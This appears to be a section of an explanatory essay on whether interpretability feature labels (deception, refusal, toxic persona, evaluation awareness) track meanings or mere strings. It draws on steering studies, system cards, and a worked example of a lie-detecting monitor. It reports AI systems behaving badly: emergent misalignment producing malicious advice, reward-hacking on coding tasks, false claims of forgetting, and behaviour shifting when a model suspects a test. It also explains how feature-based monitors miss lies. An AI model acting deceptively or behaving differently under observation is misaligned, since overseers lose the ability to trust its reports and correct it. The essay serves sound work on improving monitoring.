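Many of the claims below rely on steering, so it helps to be exact about what it tests. In its simplest form, steering replaces the state x with

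x′ = x + αdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the state and α is a strength that the researcher picks. The encoder weights, which determine what activates the feature, don't appear in this formula at all. Two features with the same direction produce the same steered text, even if one responds to a string and the other to a meaning.

A feature that makes "wait" more likely might respond to the word itself or to the model detecting an error. Amplifying either kind of feature fills the text with "wait", so that result is not evidence that the feature represents reflection.

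Switching a feature off is a little more informative:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

The change now depends on fᵢ, the feature's own activation, so the test shows whether the feature matters where it is active. A feature that follows a string can still pass. For example, a feature for the word "hidden" would pass on Lim and colleagues' prompts.

Steering shows that a direction affects behaviour, which a list of examples can't do. It is better evidence that the feature represents a meaning when the effect can't come from promoting a few words. For example, the label "bananas" would be more convincing if steering with the feature made the model describe a curved yellow fruit without naming it.

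A feature that detects something well isn't necessarily useful for steering. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied a feature in a 27-billion-parameter model that helps distinguish things the model knows about from things it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary classifier did about as well. Steering with several such features induced hallucinations, though it had seemed to improve calibration.

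### Anthropic's safety-related features

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for subjects including deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, unsafe code and biological weapons. For most of these features, the evidence was a handful of top-activating examples and a steering experiment. They wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, and that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

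The examples vary in how well they rule out the possibility that a feature follows a string. Three of the five published passages for the "biding time / hiding strength" feature contain a form of the phrase "bide one's time". The other two describe a man who holds his peace for nearly ten years and a people whose army is still too weak, so the phrase can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is stronger for the backdoor feature, which was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These images contain none of the words in the feature's text examples.

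The steering results also differ. With the unsafe-code feature set to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program that reserved one byte too few, causing a buffer overflow, where data spills past the memory set aside for it. Promoting words like "vulnerability" would not obviously produce that mistake, so the feature probably does influence how safely the model writes code. The backdoor feature made Claude write a working backdoor, but the code included a variable called "socket_backdoor". A feature that only promotes the word "backdoor" might do the same, because the model would then write code to fit the name.

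When Templeton and colleagues told Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have forgotten it, which it can't do. A feature for internal conflict was active just before that answer. All five of the feature's published examples contain "quandary", "torn" or "conflicted", but it was also active on this request to forget, which suggests that it can activate without those words. When the researchers raised the feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word. However, raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer, so the change in behaviour doesn't confirm the "conflict" label specifically.

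If these features turned out to respond to particular strings rather than to deception, Anthropic's modest claim would mostly hold, because the steering effects would still be real, but a monitor that used the same features to detect lies would probably fail.

### Refusals and set phrases

Refusal features are hard to label because models word refusals so uniformly. A feature that separates refusals from other answers might respond to a harmful request, represent the decision to refuse, or just raise the probability of "I cannot". All three kinds of feature would be active on nearly the same chats.

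Templeton and colleagues asked Claude how to make methamphetamine and estimated which features contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal. The largest contribution came from a feature that is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Those subjects share little vocabulary, which supports labelling the feature as harm. But the feature could instead be responding to a long list of alarming words, and the experiment covers only one question.

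A feature labeled "harmful request" or "refusal" may follow particular words instead of the meaning, which can be tested with text where the two don't match. "How do I kill a frozen process on my computer?" contains an alarming word but is harmless, and a request can describe a dangerous mixture without naming a drug. In outputs, "I cannot find my keys" contains a common refusal phrase but isn't a refusal, while "Let's talk about something else" can be a refusal without that phrase. Steering alone wouldn't show whether a feature represents refusal or only the phrase. A model that has written "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, so a feature that only promotes those two words could control the whole answer.

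### OpenAI's persona features

The label matters less in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. After OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested "Rob a bank" when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers looked for the cause in four steps.

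1. They recorded the average activation of 2.1 million SAE features on 44 test prompts, before and after the training.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
3. They steered with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. Only then did they label the ten, from top-activating examples and promoted tokens.

The strongest feature was number 10, labeled "toxic persona" because its top examples are mostly quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison.

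Wang and colleagues say that these features are active on tokens that don't obviously relate to the concept, unlike features that always respond to certain words or short expressions. Feature 10 is also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. The models received the same 44 prompts before and after training, so different input strings can't explain the rise where the activations come from the prompt itself.

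The most useful evidence comes from behaviour that played no part in choosing the feature. Feature 10 became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the scores showed no misalignment. It could therefore serve as a warning sign almost regardless of how it is labelled.

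The explanation that GPT-4o takes on a persona depends much more on the label. If feature 10 follows a crude style of speech, the steering and the warning would still work, but the persona would poorly explain why. Consistent characters and consistent styles are hard to separate in fiction. Testing the feature on a polite villain who gives dangerous advice and a foul-mouthed mechanic who gives good advice would help separate the two. Wang and colleagues also note that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could reproduce it at will.

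### Deception features and reports of experience

In the debate over whether language models are conscious, one argument depends mostly on feature labels. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. They steered with two to four features at a time, from a set with labels about deception and roleplay. The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them.

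If the labels are right, this result is surprising, because we would expect a model that is only playing a part to claim consciousness more often when its roleplay features are stronger. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model's denials of consciousness may be the roleplay, though they don't claim that the model is conscious.

To check that the features concern honesty in general, they applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it scored higher with suppression in 28 of 29 categories. This is the best evidence for the labels, but the comparison has no baseline, and amplification could lower accuracy by damaging the model's answers. Scores for the unsteered model and for equally strong steering with unrelated features would show how much of the gap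 reflects honesty.

DeLeeuw and colleagues' results count against the honesty reading. Both studies steered the same model through the same company's SAE and used a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". When DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed the feature, the lie about snails did not change. If the feature controls honesty, suppressing it should have had some effect. However, the model told the lie in a game it was explicitly ordered to win, and that order may have outweighed the effect of suppressing the feature.

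The features might also act on set phrases. Chat models usually deny consciousness in nearly identical words, such as "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience". If the features promote that formula, suppressing them would remove the denial without making the model any more honest. Berg and colleagues report two results that make a general loosening of safety training unlikely. The same steering produced no claims of experience after three control prompts that didn't ask the model to focus on itself, and it had little effect on responses to violent, sexual or political requests that models learn to refuse. But a feature for one formula could still have its effect mainly when the prompt to focus on itself has already weakened the model's denial.

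They themselves raise a further objection, that the model may be imitating human descriptions of experience from its training text without representing this as roleplay, in which case the roleplay features would not be involved. Templeton and colleagues made a similar point about Claude in 2024, that features for emotions or consciousness might be active when a model talks about itself only because it is explaining that it has no emotions.

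Asking the model a question with a known answer would help test the deception label. If suppressing the features also makes the model say yes to "Do you have a body?", they affect how readily it agrees. Even if every label were wrong, these directions would still change what the model says about itself, but that change would not support the inference about honesty.

### System cards

System cards are the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, was the company's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability, the field that SAEs belong to. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Anthropic experimented with SAE features, among other practical tools, to investigate behaviour.

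Such features were more widely used by April 2026, when Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on "transgressive action" features. An online summary of that card, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that monitored training transcripts using features for deception, reward hacking, distress and awareness of being tested. A related page, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

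When features are used only to select transcripts for closer reading, wrong labels do limited damage because readers can catch false positives. Someone who opens a transcript flagged for deception can see that the model was summarising a detective novel. But if the model lies in plain words and the features don't activate, readers will miss the lie because the transcript is never flagged.

Awareness of being tested raises a different problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines a figure for this awareness from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence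 links awareness of the test to a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

This claim relies on interpreting internal signals, so it depends on what those signals respond to. Artificial tests tend to contain recognisable details, such as invented company names and suspiciously convenient evidence. A feature that responds to these details might be active whether or not the model has concluded that it is in a test. Requests to write an exam or debug a software test would show whether the word "test" is enough to activate the feature. Transcripts of real work that happen to contain an odd company name would give the false positive rate needed for comparison with the 43%.

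In a post, cheema objects that the card reports how often awareness seems to influence a choice, but says little about whether awareness makes the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic had inhibited representations of evaluation awareness in an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz quotes its finding that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test when someone tried to misuse it in real use.

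A third reading would be that the representations partly follow alarming wording, so inhibiting them could make harmful requests harder for the model to recognise, whatever it believes about being tested. Mowshowitz also reports that the steering made the model mention being tested less often but generally had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. This would be expected if the steering directions control the wording more than the awareness itself.

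### Misses in monitoring and false positives in audits

The harm a wrong label causes depends on who uses it. Suppose an AI agent writes 10,000 reports, and 500 contain a lie. A deception feature is active on 10% of those 500 and 1% of the honest reports.

| Reports | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with a lie | 50 | 450 |
| 9,500 honest | 95 | 9,405 |

The right-hand column matters most for monitoring. A report on which the feature does not activate still has a 4.6% chance of containing a lie (450 out of 9,855), barely less than the 5% for reports in general. Someone who assumed these reports were honest would miss nine lies out of ten. The share missed would probably be higher in languages and alphabets that were rare in training, where labels tend to be less reliable.

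An auditor usually looks at cases where the feature is active (the left-hand column) and asks what they reveal about the model. Here 50 of the 145 alarms are correct, or 34%. If the feature follows words about deception, it will also activate on honest reports about fraud cases or phishing emails. Suppose that raises its activation rate on honest reports from 1% to 5%. False alarms then increase from 95 to 475, and only about 10% of all alarms are correct. This barely affects a monitor that relies on the feature being inactive, since a report that raises no alarm now has a 4.7% chance of containing a lie. But the auditor could easily accuse an honest model of deception, or conclude that a model knows it is being tested when its input only contains the word "test".

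An audit therefore needs honest test sentences full of suspicious words, such as sentences from a report on a fraud trial or a trip to Deception Island, while a monitor needs lies told without those words, such as a false claim about the speaker's identity.
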